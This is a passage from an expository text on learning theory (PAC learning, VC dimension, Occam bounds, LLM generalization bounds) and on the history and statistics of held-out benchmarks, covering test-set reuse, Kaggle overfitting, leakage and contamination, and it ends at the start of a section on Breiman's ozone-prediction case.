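This is a 3-term DNF rule, since it has three alternatives. A doctor can read it as three kinds of patient at risk. An equivalent rule takes one condition from each alternative in every possible way, joins the three with "or", and requires all the resulting clauses to hold. With the initials W, K, O, A, S and B for the six conditions, it is

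(W and K) or (O and A) or (S and B).

This is a 3-CNF formula, in conjunctive normal form with at most three conditions in each clause. It gives the same answer as the original formula for every patient, but few readers would see the three kinds of patient in it. If each alternative had ten conditions instead of two, it would have a thousand clauses.

The longer form is easy to learn. With 30 yes-no facts, there are 34,280 clauses of up to three different facts. The learner treats each clause as a single yes-no fact and then strikes out clauses the same way it struck out requirements for the elephant.

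Learning the rule in its own form is hard because a difficult puzzle can be rewritten as a case of it. The puzzle is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. In the learning version, each point has a yes-no variable. Each point gives a positive example, in which its own variable is "no" and all the others are "yes". Each link gives a negative example, in which the variables for its two ends are "no" and the rest are "yes".

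If a colouring exists, the rule can have one alternative per colour. The red alternative requires a "yes" from every point that isn't red. It accepts the positive example for each red point, because the only "no" in that example comes from the red point itself. No alternative accepts a negative example, because the two "no"s come from the ends of a link, which have different colours. Pitt and Valiant also prove the converse: any 3-term DNF rule that fits all the examples yields a colouring. If ε is small enough, the learner has to get every example right, so a fast learner would solve the puzzle quickly. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard.

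Allowing a few extra alternatives doesn't always help. Pitt and Valiant show that rules with four alternatives remain hard to learn even if the answer may have five. But these worst-case results rest on examples specially constructed to encode a colouring problem, and real data, such as a hospital's records, need not have that structure. Pitt and Valiant note that learning may still be feasible for natural kinds of distribution.

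The easy form has a cost too, which shows up in the number of examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula for finite classes gives the following:

| | 3-term DNF | 3-CNF |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the number of rules, with 30 variables | 3⁹⁰ | 2³⁴²⁸⁰ |
| Examples that suffice | 2,070 | 475,314 |
| Known fast method for every distribution | none | striking out clauses |

A learner with plenty of data but limited computing time should therefore use the less readable form, while the readable form may be better for a learner with only a few thousand cases and ample computing time. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* points out that rules proved hard to learn in one form may still be easy to learn in another. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, however, some rules are hard to learn in any form.

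In another result from this theory, lowering the error makes the model harder to read. Hosking and colleagues describe Robert Schapire's proof that an algorithm which can always do slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution, can be turned into one with an error as low as one likes. Schapire's construction trains three predictors, the later ones on examples chosen to expose the weaknesses of the earlier ones, and takes a majority vote. If each predictor errs on at most a third of the distribution it was trained on, the vote errs on at most 26% of the original distribution. Repeating the step twice, with the votes as the new predictors, lowers this limit to about 7% and uses 27 of the original predictors. Each of the 27 might be a short rule, but a person would have to follow all of them to understand a prediction.

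### Noisy data and infinite classes

Heart patients with identical readings can have different outcomes, so no rule fits them all. The theory deals with this by changing the target. In agnostic learning, the learner no longer assumes that the true rule is in *H*, or even that there is one. Its expected error only has to come close to that of the best rule in the class:

$$\Pr\Big[\text{expected error}(f) \le \min_{g\in H}\text{expected error}(g) + \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

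The natural method is to pick the rule in *H* with the lowest training error. If the training error of every rule in *H* is within ε/2 of its expected error, the chosen rule's expected error is at most ε above the best rule's. This is because the chosen rule's expected error is at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's training error, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's expected error.

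Noise makes learning much more expensive. A single mistake no longer rules out a rule, so the learner has to compare error rates, and the chance error in a rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. The standard bound for a finite class is

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

For the conjunctions of 30 variables, this raises the number of examples from 752 to about 30,600.

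These formulas do not work for a class with infinitely many rules, such as all straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by 1971, well before Valiant's paper. They counted the different ways the rules can label a given set of cases, instead of counting the rules themselves.

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible yes-or-no labellings, and a line can produce all of them. Four points always have a labelling that no line can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from them. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from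 the other pair. For linear rules with *n* inputs, the VC dimension is *n* + 1.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that once the number of cases *m* exceeds a model class's VC dimension *d*, the class can label those cases in at most (*em*/*d*)ᵈ ways, where *e* is about 2.718. A hundred points have about 10³⁰ possible two-class labellings, and straight lines can produce fewer than 744,000 of them. Most labellings therefore fit no line, so a good fit is evidence that the line will have low error on new cases.

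Sterkenburg (2024) sets out the central theorem in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error learns a class in the agnostic sense if the class's VC dimension *d* is finite, and no method does if it is infinite. The number of examples required is (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors. The theorem does not cover computing time, and for many classes nobody knows a fast way to find the rule with the lowest training error.

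Hosking and colleagues quote an explicit bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \frac{E}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4\times\text{training error}}{E}}\right)$$

$$E = \frac{4}{m}\left[d\left(\ln\frac{2m}{d}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right]$$

It holds for any distribution, any sample size and any kind of model with VC dimension *d*. That generality makes it very cautious. Suppose a linear rule based on creatinine and ejection fraction, so that *d* = 3, misclassifies a quarter of the 299 heart patients. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an expected error of at most 73%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Bringing the guarantee down to 30% would take about 17,000 patients. (Bounds based on a held-out test set don't involve the VC dimension and are much tighter.)

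### Vapnik's selection rule

A loose bound can still be useful for comparing models. Vapnik's method, structural risk minimization, starts from a series of nested classes, each more flexible than the one before. The analyst fixes the order before looking at the data, then finds the rule with the lowest training error in each class. As the classes grow, the training error falls but the penalty in the bound rises. The analyst chooses the class where the sum of the two is smallest.

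In this made-up case, there are 10,000 examples, δ is 0.05 and the penalty comes from the formula above.

| VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The rule selects the class with VC dimension 12, although two other classes fit the training data better.

Mallows's and Akaike's criteria estimate predictive error, while Vapnik's method minimizes a guaranteed upper limit on it. Vapnik's penalty doesn't require any of the models to be correct, and it accounts for the search within each class. It also applies to models of any form, including pairs like the two cherry-tree equations. The analyst still has to use judgement in choosing the classes and their order.

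The penalty depends on a model's flexibility rather than its length. Hosking and colleagues mention linear models with billions of terms whose VC dimension is small because their coefficients are small relative to the spread of the data. Such a model can predict reliably when fitted to far fewer cases than it has terms, but it has too many terms for anyone to read.

### Identifying and imitating

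Vapnik, in *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, a set of lecture slides, describes the difference from classical statistics as one between two goals. Let α₀ stand for the parameters of the true function, α for the estimated ones and *R* for expected error. Classical statistics tries to identify the function, which means getting the parameters close to the true ones:

$$\lVert \alpha-\alpha_0\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

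Vapnik's theory tries only to imitate it, which means getting the expected error close to the lowest achievable:

$$R(\alpha)-R(\alpha_0) \le \varepsilon$$

An equation can predict almost as well as the true rule while attributing the effect to the wrong input. Suppose the output is *x*₁ plus noise of variance 1, and a second input *x*₂ has no effect of its own. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The true coefficients are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. If an analyst reverses them, the estimates are at a distance of 1.41 from the true parameters, but the expected squared error is only 1.02, compared with 1 for the true rule.

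Vapnik argues for the easier goal of imitation because identification becomes hopeless with many inputs. If approximating a function of one input takes *N* terms, approximating an equally smooth function of *n* inputs takes *N*ⁿ. With five terms per input, a model using the eleven facts about the heart patients would need nearly 49 million coefficients, and even more patients to estimate them. Imitation requires only that the number of cases be large enough relative to the VC dimension of the class of functions.

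Part of this advantage comes from aiming only to predict nearly as well as the best rule in a given class. Sterkenburg splits the chosen rule's expected error into the error of the best rule in the class and the excess over that error. Vapnik's bounds limit only the excess, and the best rule in a small class may be poor. The bounds still hold in that case, unlike a classical confidence interval from a wrongly specified equation.

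### Whether simpler rules predict better

Learning theory seems to supply a proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Anselm Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any fast method that always finds a nearly shortest rule fitting the observations is a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense.

The bound for finite classes explains why. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules can be written in at most 100 bits. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1,493 examples. A rule this short that fits all of them probably has an expected error below 5%, because there are too few short rules for a bad one to fit by luck.

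A partial converse also holds. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) recounts that Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved in 1990 that, for many classes, anything learnable can also be learned by finding a relatively short rule that fits. The proof requires that adding a list of exceptions to a rule in the class gives another rule in the class. The rule's length in their proof depended on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence.

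But the proof depends only on the number of rules, not on their length. An analyst could choose 2¹⁰¹ rules in advance, each a billion bits long, and the same 1,493 examples would suffice. Cosma Shalizi raises this objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), and Judea Pearl made the same observation about similar results in 1978. A rule's length also depends on the notation used to write it, and the bound gives no reason to prefer one notation over another.

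Counting parameters doesn't work either, as Vapnik's standard example shows. The rules that output "yes" when sin(*ax*) is positive and "no" when it is negative have a single parameter, *a*, and anybody who knows some trigonometry can read them. Yet the VC dimension of this class is infinite. At the points *x* = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting *a* to 101π gives yes, no, yes, and setting it to 1,011π gives no, yes, no. Other values give the remaining six labellings, and every labelling of any number of points spaced in this way can be produced similarly. A perfect fit on these points is therefore no evidence that the rule will predict well.

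Vapnik replaces Occam's razor with the advice to explain the facts using a function from the set with the smallest VC dimension, meaning a set that is easy to falsify. Sterkenburg thinks this is still a version of Occam's razor if "simple" describes a class of rules rather than an individual rule. VC dimension is a reasonable measure of a class's simplicity because it doesn't depend on how the rules are written. Choosing a simple class is then a means to an end, since a guarantee of low excess error requires a class with a finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a better guarantee.

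The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose. For any class there are sources of data on which its best rule predicts badly, so no general proof can show that simple classes lead to low error. Sterkenburg accepts this and argues only that people should express what they already know about a problem in as simple a class as they can. If the class didn't have to express that knowledge, the advice would be to pick a class containing one rule, which would leave nothing to learn from the data.

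This limited defence seems right, but it gives little support to the preference for readable models. Even a short formula can belong to a class that is far too flexible, as the sine rules do, and a model with a billion terms can belong to a simple class. In practice, readability and simplicity often go together. Straight lines are both easier to read and less flexible than curves of higher degree, which may be why the preference for short equations has served statisticians well.

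### Other sources and large neural networks

All these guarantees assume that the training examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. If the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the earlier example fell from 0.99 to zero at a new hospital, the imitation's expected squared error would rise from 1.02 to 3, while the true rule's would stay at 1. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Kevin Kelly's related objection that people act on their beliefs and their actions can change the source.

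The classical bounds also fail to explain why large neural networks predict well. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that standard image-recognition networks could fit their training images perfectly even when the labels were replaced with random ones. No network trained on random labels can do better than guessing on new images, yet the same networks predicted well when trained on the real labels. A bound that depends only on the class of functions, the training error and the number of examples is the same in both cases, so it can't guarantee better accuracy than guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), citing Zhang's work among others, describes the classical bounds for such networks as often vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful.

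More recent bounds depend on the particular function that training produced. The penalty for each function depends on how far a computer can compress its description, much as in the Occam theorem. A network with billions of parameters can therefore have a small penalty if a short file is enough to reconstruct it. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for large language models in 2024.

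Non-vacuous bounds can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features active inside a model. It reports these figures for the loss in predicting the next piece of text, in bits (lower is better).

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |
| Guaranteed upper limit | 14.84 | 13.60 |
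| Measured | 7.37 | 6.43 |

For GPT-2 Small, a loss of 7.37 bits is like choosing at random among 165 continuations. The guaranteed limit is like choosing among about 29,000, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000, and it took 200,000 calibration samples to reach. With 32,000 samples, the limit was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing at random from the whole vocabulary.

Guarantees can be much tighter for a model built for the purpose. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a language model of four billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The second copy's update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible than the first's and kept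 84 to 97% of its accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

The penalty for compressed size, in a slightly simplified form, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *C* is the size of the update in bits and *m* the number of training problems. In three of the four domains, there were between 440,000 and 505,000 problems and the penalty was 7 or 8 points. Working backwards, the update must have taken up roughly a kilobyte.

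The four billion original parameters don't count towards *C*, because they were fixed before this training began. Excluding them is legitimate only if the original model had not already learned from the same problems, which is hard to rule out for public collections of mathematics questions. The guarantee also applies to the compressed model, while an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model was more accurate but had only a vacuous bound. Zhu and colleagues add that their bounds fail if the model is used on a different kind of problem, unless labelled examples of that kind are available, and that nobody has yet shown that much larger models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

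Sterkenburg observes that people who build such models usually justify them by their scores on a separate test set, and seldom by the formal properties of the learning method.

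## How scores on held-out data became the working rule

An engineer set out much of the practice of choosing the model with the best score on held-out cases in 1959, twenty-five years before Valiant's paper on learning theory. The practice took hold in the late 1980s, mainly because a government agency wanted to know whether the work it funded was making progress, and because researchers found it convenient to work on the same data. The history therefore doesn't support crediting learning theory with the rule.

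### Shared data and its funders

Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Highleyman's doctoral work on machines that read handwritten characters. Highleyman mailed his data to other researchers, who could try their own methods on it. By 1973, repeated testing was common enough that Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned against it in their textbook on pattern recognition. They wrote that someone who repeatedly tests a classifier on the same cases and refines it after each test is in effect "training on the testing data".

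DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for much of the early work on artificial intelligence and had heard many promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. In the same decade, John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the government's spending on machine translation. He concluded that researchers were impressed by elegant theories of language that did not produce good translations, and American funding for the field nearly stopped for many years.

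In the mid-1980s, when many agencies were again reluctant to fund artificial intelligence, the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne proposed stricter evaluation to restart work on speech recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology created shared data sets for the programme, and Wayne judged its success by the results on them. One of these sets, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in 1988 with 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, already divided into training and test parts. According to the speech researcher Kenneth Church, quoted in *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), funders could now measure progress, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

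In *Obituary*, a tribute to the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, the linguist Mark Liberman (2010) called this arrangement the common task method. Competitors all get the same training data, and a referee scores their predictions on test data they cannot see. DARPA later used the method for machine translation, fingerprint recognition and many other problems. Many small improvements typically cut error rates by a fixed percentage each year until the rates levelled off.

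In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of data sets on a server for anyone to download. It grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, an early machine-learning researcher, recalled that people adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how such data sets, with a fixed split into training and test cases, became benchmarks, which are shared tasks the community uses to rank its methods. Using public data also countered the suspicion that researchers had invented data to suit their algorithm.

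ImageNet applied the same method to a much larger collection of photographs, which about 49,000 online workers had labelled. In an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. In 2012 a deep neural network won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most researchers in the field soon switched to deep networks.

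Freiesleben and Zezulka call the resulting standard the "iron rule", a name they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Under this rule, researchers justify a new algorithm by beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Hardt (2025) adds in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that "anything goes" on the training set. Researchers don't have to explain why a method works or what its parameters mean.

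Under this rule, modelers no longer needed to know the subject. The film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and 5,169 teams entered. The data were a table of customers and films with most of the ratings missing, and Barocas and colleagues observe that understanding film or psychology was neither necessary nor helpful. They add that researchers with the best score in Chinese-to-English translation may even point out that none of them speaks Chinese, as evidence that they didn't tailor the method to the language. A model could win such a contest while meeting only one of Cox and Wermuth's requirements, an adequate fit.

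### How much was due to theory

Learning theory supplied some of the methods that scored best. MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. On its list of results from February 1999, a plain linear classifier misclassified 12% of the test images. The best entry misclassified 0.7%. It combined several neural networks using a method derived from Schapire's proof that weak predictors can be made into a strong one. A support vector machine, a kind of classifier that came out of Vapnik's theory, tied for second place with an error rate of 0.8%.

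But the ranking was based on errors on the test images, not on the theoretical bounds. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) consider those bounds much too loose for practical use. Researchers switched to deep networks without any useful guarantee from these bounds.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarks had narrowed the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, recounts their observation that boosting, support vector machines and several other approaches faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson blame this partly on benchmarks that reward accuracy alone, because deep networks can reliably gain accuracy by growing larger. If only the top score earns a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally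 advancing proven methods". On their account, benchmarks largely determined which theories researchers kept studying.

PAC learning therefore did little to replace the older standard. It gave researchers a precise definition of their goal and a few excellent algorithms, but their way to compete came from Wayne's programme and Aha's server, neither of which depended on a theorem about learning.

### Why a test score needs no theory of the model

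Scoring a model requires only its predictions and the true outputs. On Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, contestants traditionally submit only a list of predictions. If a model is fixed before testing, each test case can be treated as a random draw in which the chance of a wrong prediction equals the model's expected error. How closely the error rate in the test sample matches the expected error therefore doesn't depend on how the model reaches its predictions.

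Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives the size of the likely discrepancy. For *n* independent test cases and any margin ε,

$$\Pr\big[|\text{test error}-\text{expected error}|>\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With a margin of one percentage point, the right-hand side falls to 5% when *n* is ln 40/0.0002, so 18,445 test cases are enough. For *k* models, adding up the individual chances, as in the bound for finite classes, multiplies the right-hand side by *k*. The required number of cases becomes

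$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

and grows only with the logarithm of *k*:

| Models chosen in advance | Test cases that put every score within one point, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 |

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the model's flexibility, so it needs far fewer cases. If a model misclassifies 25% of 600 held-out patients, the inequality puts its expected error at no more than 30%. Vapnik's bound needed about 17,000 patients to give the same limit.

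Small test sets still leave wide margins of error. For 60 heart patients, the inequality gives 17.5 percentage points either way. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, it gives 1.4 points, which is too cautious when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.8%, the usual approximation gives about 0.2 points. The first and second places on the 1999 list were ten images, or 0.1 points, apart, so chance could easily have decided their order. Barocas and colleagues note that researchers rarely run the statistical tests that would support a claim to have beaten the previous best.

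Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together justify reading a test score as an estimate of expected error. The test cases must be independent of the model, drawn independently from the source that the estimate is about, and numerous enough. Meeting these conditions can take work. LeCun and his colleagues made MNIST from a training set of digits written by Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high school students. They mixed the two groups so that the new training and test sets would represent the same population of writers.

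### Reusing a test set

The figure of 52,984 cases assumes that someone picked all 1,000 models before seeing any scores. With benchmarks, however, a researcher tests a model, looks at the score, changes something and tests again, while other researchers read the published results and do the same. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advise analysts in their textbook to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but researchers evaluate models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times.

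Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that an analyst who lets each score determine the next model has to account for all the models that other scores would have led to. If each score sends the analyst one of two ways, then after twenty scores the analyst could have arrived at any of over a million models, although only twenty have been tested. This is the problem Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths, applied to a test set.

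One of their experiments resembles Freedman's columns of noise. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 inputs of pure noise and a random yes-or-no output, and used half for training and half for testing. Their imaginary analyst picked the 500 inputs most strongly correlated with the output in the training half, dropped those whose correlation in the test half was weak or had the opposite sign, and combined the rest into a simple vote. The vote was right for over 63% of the test half but only about 50% of fresh cases, and no rule can do better than 50% on such data. The analyst acted in good faith, using the test set only to confirm choices made on the training data.

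A cheat can do as much damage without looking at the inputs. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, imagine a contestant who submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer for each case. The majority vote combines the small advantages of the kept lists. If 4,000 cases determine the public score, the kept lists are right roughly 50.6% of the time on average, and a vote among the 500 or so kept from 1,000 submissions is right about 61% of the time. On any other cases, the vote is right half the time. If the contestant had fixed 1,000 lists in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have put every list's score within 3.6 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

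The remedies limit what analysts learn about the test set. Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the held-out cases. It compares a model's scores on the training and test sets, and if the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics without revealing much about any one person. An analyst who learns almost nothing about any single test case can't fit a model to it. In the noise experiment, the program kept the analyst from overfitting the test set, and in a second experiment with twenty useful inputs, the analyst still found a good classifier.

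Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.1, the announced score can improve only about ten times, however many models the contestant submits. This keeps the number of possible sequences of announced scores small enough for Hoeffding's inequality to cover every model that could be submitted in any of them.

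The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the announced score is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within about 22 percentage points of the truth. That margin is larger than the 11 points that the cheat gained. But it grows slowly with the number of submissions. A million submissions would raise it to about 26 points, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard they would allow the cheat to get nearly every answer right. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the Ladder's actual bias was small.

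Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The ranking barely changed, because little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

### What the Kaggle records show

In an earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork's group had cited Kaggle's contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. This claim can be checked because Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which determines the ranking contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. If contestants overfit the public part, they should score worse on the private part.

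In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the public and private parts of the test data in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the contests with larger gaps had some other flaw. In one, on brain recordings from seven people, the organizers had not divided the test cases at random between the public and private parts. Another had only 100 private test cases.

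The Kaggle contests are better evidence about ordinary practice than the constructed examples, because contestants wanted to climb the public ranking and used many kinds of model. They are weaker evidence about the effects of unlimited submissions, since Kaggle restricts how often a team may submit. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that these limits matter much, but all the contests had them, so the results can't show whether that is right.

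Several explanations may each account for part of the result. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best already behave like the Ladder. Publishing only clear improvements has a similar effect on a whole field. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between competing models. If a thousand models make nearly the same mistakes, a misleading score is much less likely to arise by chance than if their mistakes were unrelated. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), having many possible labels also helps. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is almost always wrong, so its score reveals very little about the correct labels.

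Another explanation resembles the Occam theorem. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes a proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang. They ask how many bits of instruction an expert would need to reproduce the model, if the expert knew the field but nothing learned from the test set. If 200 bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2²⁰⁰ that such instructions could specify. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them, puts each model's score on 50,000 test images within 3.8 percentage points of its true value. The instructions don't have to include the parameters, because the expert can get them by training on the public data. An instruction such as "the usual network, but twice as deep" takes very few bits.

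Choosing settings by their score sometimes picks the wrong ones. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed a large collection of automatic searches for the best settings of a learning method. In about 40% of them, the search replaced an earlier choice with one that scored better on the validation data but did worse on separate test cases. The rest showed no sign of this kind of overfitting.

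### Rankings and scores

Hardt thinks a benchmark's ranking deserves more trust than its scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he reports that the order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agrees with their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built a data set called ImageNot from noisy material on the web, as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the order came out the same. The accuracy figures themselves do not carry over, even between similar data sets. (When others made new test sets for ImageNet, for example, every model scored lower.)

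One statistical reason to expect this is that competing models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the difference between their scores less subject to chance. Suppose two models err on 25% and 24% of 10,000 test cases. If their errors were unrelated, the one-point difference would have a standard error of 0.61 points and could easily be luck. If instead exactly one model is wrong on 400 cases, the first on 250 and the second on 150, the standard error is 0.20 points and the one-point difference is five times that. The cases that both models get wrong don't affect the difference.

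The ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing a method. A hospital also needs to know how many patients the chosen model will misjudge, which the ranking doesn't show. The ranking also doesn't show why one model is better than another, which is the first question a scientist in Cox and Wermuth's tradition would ask.

Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to benchmarks for language models. These models train on huge collections of text from the internet, so a worse model can score higher because its training data happened to resemble the test. He recommends training every model on the same task data before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

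Many of these benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Now add model C, which comes last on the first three tasks but falls between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks above A.

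### Leakage and contamination

Reuse has done less harm than theorists feared, but leakage has done a great deal. Leakage occurs when a model has information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. The heart-failure records, for example, include how long the hospital followed each patient. Follow-up ended when a patient died, so a short follow-up is a strong sign of death. A model with access to it would score well on held-out patients but be useless to a doctor, who cannot know the length of follow-up in advance. The eleven inputs described earlier leave it out.

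Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, collected cases from more than a decade of contests. In a contest to detect artificial signals hidden in radio-telescope data, the organizers had processed the files one class at a time, so contestants could read the answers off the file timestamps. The organizers had also matched the average strength of the artificial signals to the background, but they computed the two averages at different numerical precision, and the tiny discrepancy was enough to distinguish the signals from the background. In medical contests, the scanner model or a circle that a doctor had drawn around a suspicious mole has revealed the diagnosis.

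A random split doesn't protect against these errors, because the same clue appears in both the training and the test cases. People found them by asking how the data were produced, which is where classical statisticians start. A readable model can help, because most analysts would be suspicious of a large coefficient for the timestamp. A black box with the same flaw would get an excellent score without showing that it relied on the timestamp.

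Scientists who adopted machine learning have often made such mistakes. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies of civil war in which complex models had appeared to predict far better than logistic regression, which is easier to interpret. That advantage was due to leakage, and after they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

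For language models, the most common worry is contamination, where the test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tried gave detailed information about the standard test sets on Kaggle. A model's high mark in a professional exam might therefore reflect expertise or training on past exam papers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

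Contamination helped end the usefulness of SWE-bench Verified, once a leading programming benchmark. The benchmark gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and runs tests on the code the model writes in response. Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Because prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, there is no simple way to correct the published figures.

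Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test for language models as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model. They would replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks, such as those that contests provide. But later researchers could then no longer repeat an evaluation on the same unseen cases, which would make it harder to compare new results with old ones. People began using Aha's collection in 1987 mainly because it allowed such comparisons.

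## Breiman's case for prediction and the replies of Cox and Efron

By 2001, machine-learning researchers had ranked their methods by test error for more than a decade, but statisticians seldom reported it. Leo Breiman, who had worked in both fields, spent seven years as an academic probabilist and thirteen as a freelance consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. In a 2001 paper, he guessed that 98% of statisticians used only data models, while the other 2% used algorithmic models such as decision trees and neural networks, which predict the output without claiming to describe how nature produces it. He urged the majority to adopt more tools and to judge every model by its accuracy on a test set. The journal printed the paper with comments by four statisticians, including David Cox and Bradley Efron, and his rejoinder.

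### Ozone and chlorine

Breiman traced his view to his consulting work. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, so it could warn people the evening before a bad day. The project had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. The analysts fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, selected variables, added squares and products of the ones they kept, and selected again. The final equation raised too many false alarms on the last two years of data, which they had held out, and the project failed.

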